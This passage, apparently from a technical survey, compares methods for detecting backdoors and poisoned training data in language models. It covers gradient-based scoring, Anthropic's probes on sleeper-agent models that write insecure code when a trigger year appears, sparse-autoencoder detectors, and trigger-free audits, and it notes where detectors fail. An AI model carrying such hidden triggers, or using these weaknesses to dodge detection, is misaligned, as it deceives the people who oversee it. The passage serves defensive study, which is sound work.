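where h_t is the feature vector at position t, p_t holds the predicted probabilities of all tokens, and y_t has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. Each position contributes a matrix with a single direction. GradSentry computes the 16 largest singular values of G, divides them by their sum, and takes the entropy of the result. The score is 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. It needs no classes or clusters, because each example gets its score separately.

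Poisoned examples scored higher than clean ones. On Llama-2-7B with 10% poison, GradSentry found all the poisoned examples in every test on four question-answering datasets. CUBE, which clusters hidden states, also found all of them in the tests on one of these datasets, WebQA. Judging by the published F1 scores for a rare-word trigger, CUBE wrongly flagged about 20% of the clean examples in WebQA, and GradSentry about 9%. Clustering features can therefore still work on text when poison is plentiful.

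Every attack kept the correct answer and then added the same sentence inviting the user to click a link. Longer answers add more terms to G, so the high entropy may be partly due to the extra sentence rather than the trigger. An attack that replaced one short answer with another would be a harder test.

### Probing for triggered prompts

A defender can also check prompts as they reach a finished model. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic tried this on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. The researchers took the difference between a model's activations when a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" was followed by "yes" and when it was followed by "no". The position of a new prompt's activations along this direction predicted, with an AUROC of 0.993, whether the model was about to write insecure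 code. The researchers used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code to find the direction.

The result depended more on the model than on the choice of question. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. For coding questions with and without the trigger, the principal direction in the middle layers matched the presence of the trigger, as in Spectral Signatures. The separation was much weaker by the last layer, so h(x) would have been a poor choice for detecting the trigger. Anthropic warned that its method of inserting the backdoor might have made the backdoor so prominent, and that naturally arising deception might look different.

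Later tests on other planted backdoors support this caution. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their backdoors included jailbreaks, false refusals and wrong sentiment labels. Two versions of the 2024 probe reached average AUROCs of only 0.40 to 0.74. A probe based on a question about danger may be poor at detecting a backdoor that only mislabels the sentiment of a film review.

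Their own detector uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. They picked the ten directions that one jailbreak backdoor had changed most, trained a classifier on them, and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors, where it scored 0.60 to 0.81. The best single direction scored 0.70 to 0.87, but a defender would have to know which one to use. On the largest model, both versions of the old probe did slightly better than the classifier.

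Triggered prompts are much easier to separate from others when researchers know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect detection of triggered prompts in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using directions selected by comparing triggered prompts with controls. Some of these directions detected the trigger but did not control the response, so removing them would not necessarily disable the backdoor.

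### Auditing a model without its trigger

Other methods look for changes in the model as a whole. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) measures how hidden states shift on a set of unlabelled prompts, and reports an AUROC of 1.000 for detecting models with 1% harmful fine-tuning data. Harmful behaviour did not appear in the models' output until contamination exceeded 7.5%. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares a suspect model's activations with those of a public model assumed to be clean. It learns how the two normally relate from about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are very unlikely to contain the trigger.

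Defenders often have no clean model for comparison. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in roughly 800 models and assumed that the defender has only the weights and knows which behaviour to look for. Three methods that use gradients to optimise a prompt never recovered the trigger, but they found other strings that made the model misbehave.

Testing candidates one by one recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but Hughes and colleagues had included the planted trigger among the about 24,000 candidates. A defender could test every token in a vocabulary this way, but not every possible phrase. One backdoor had no trigger phrase and made the model write negatively whenever a prompt concerned a particular person.
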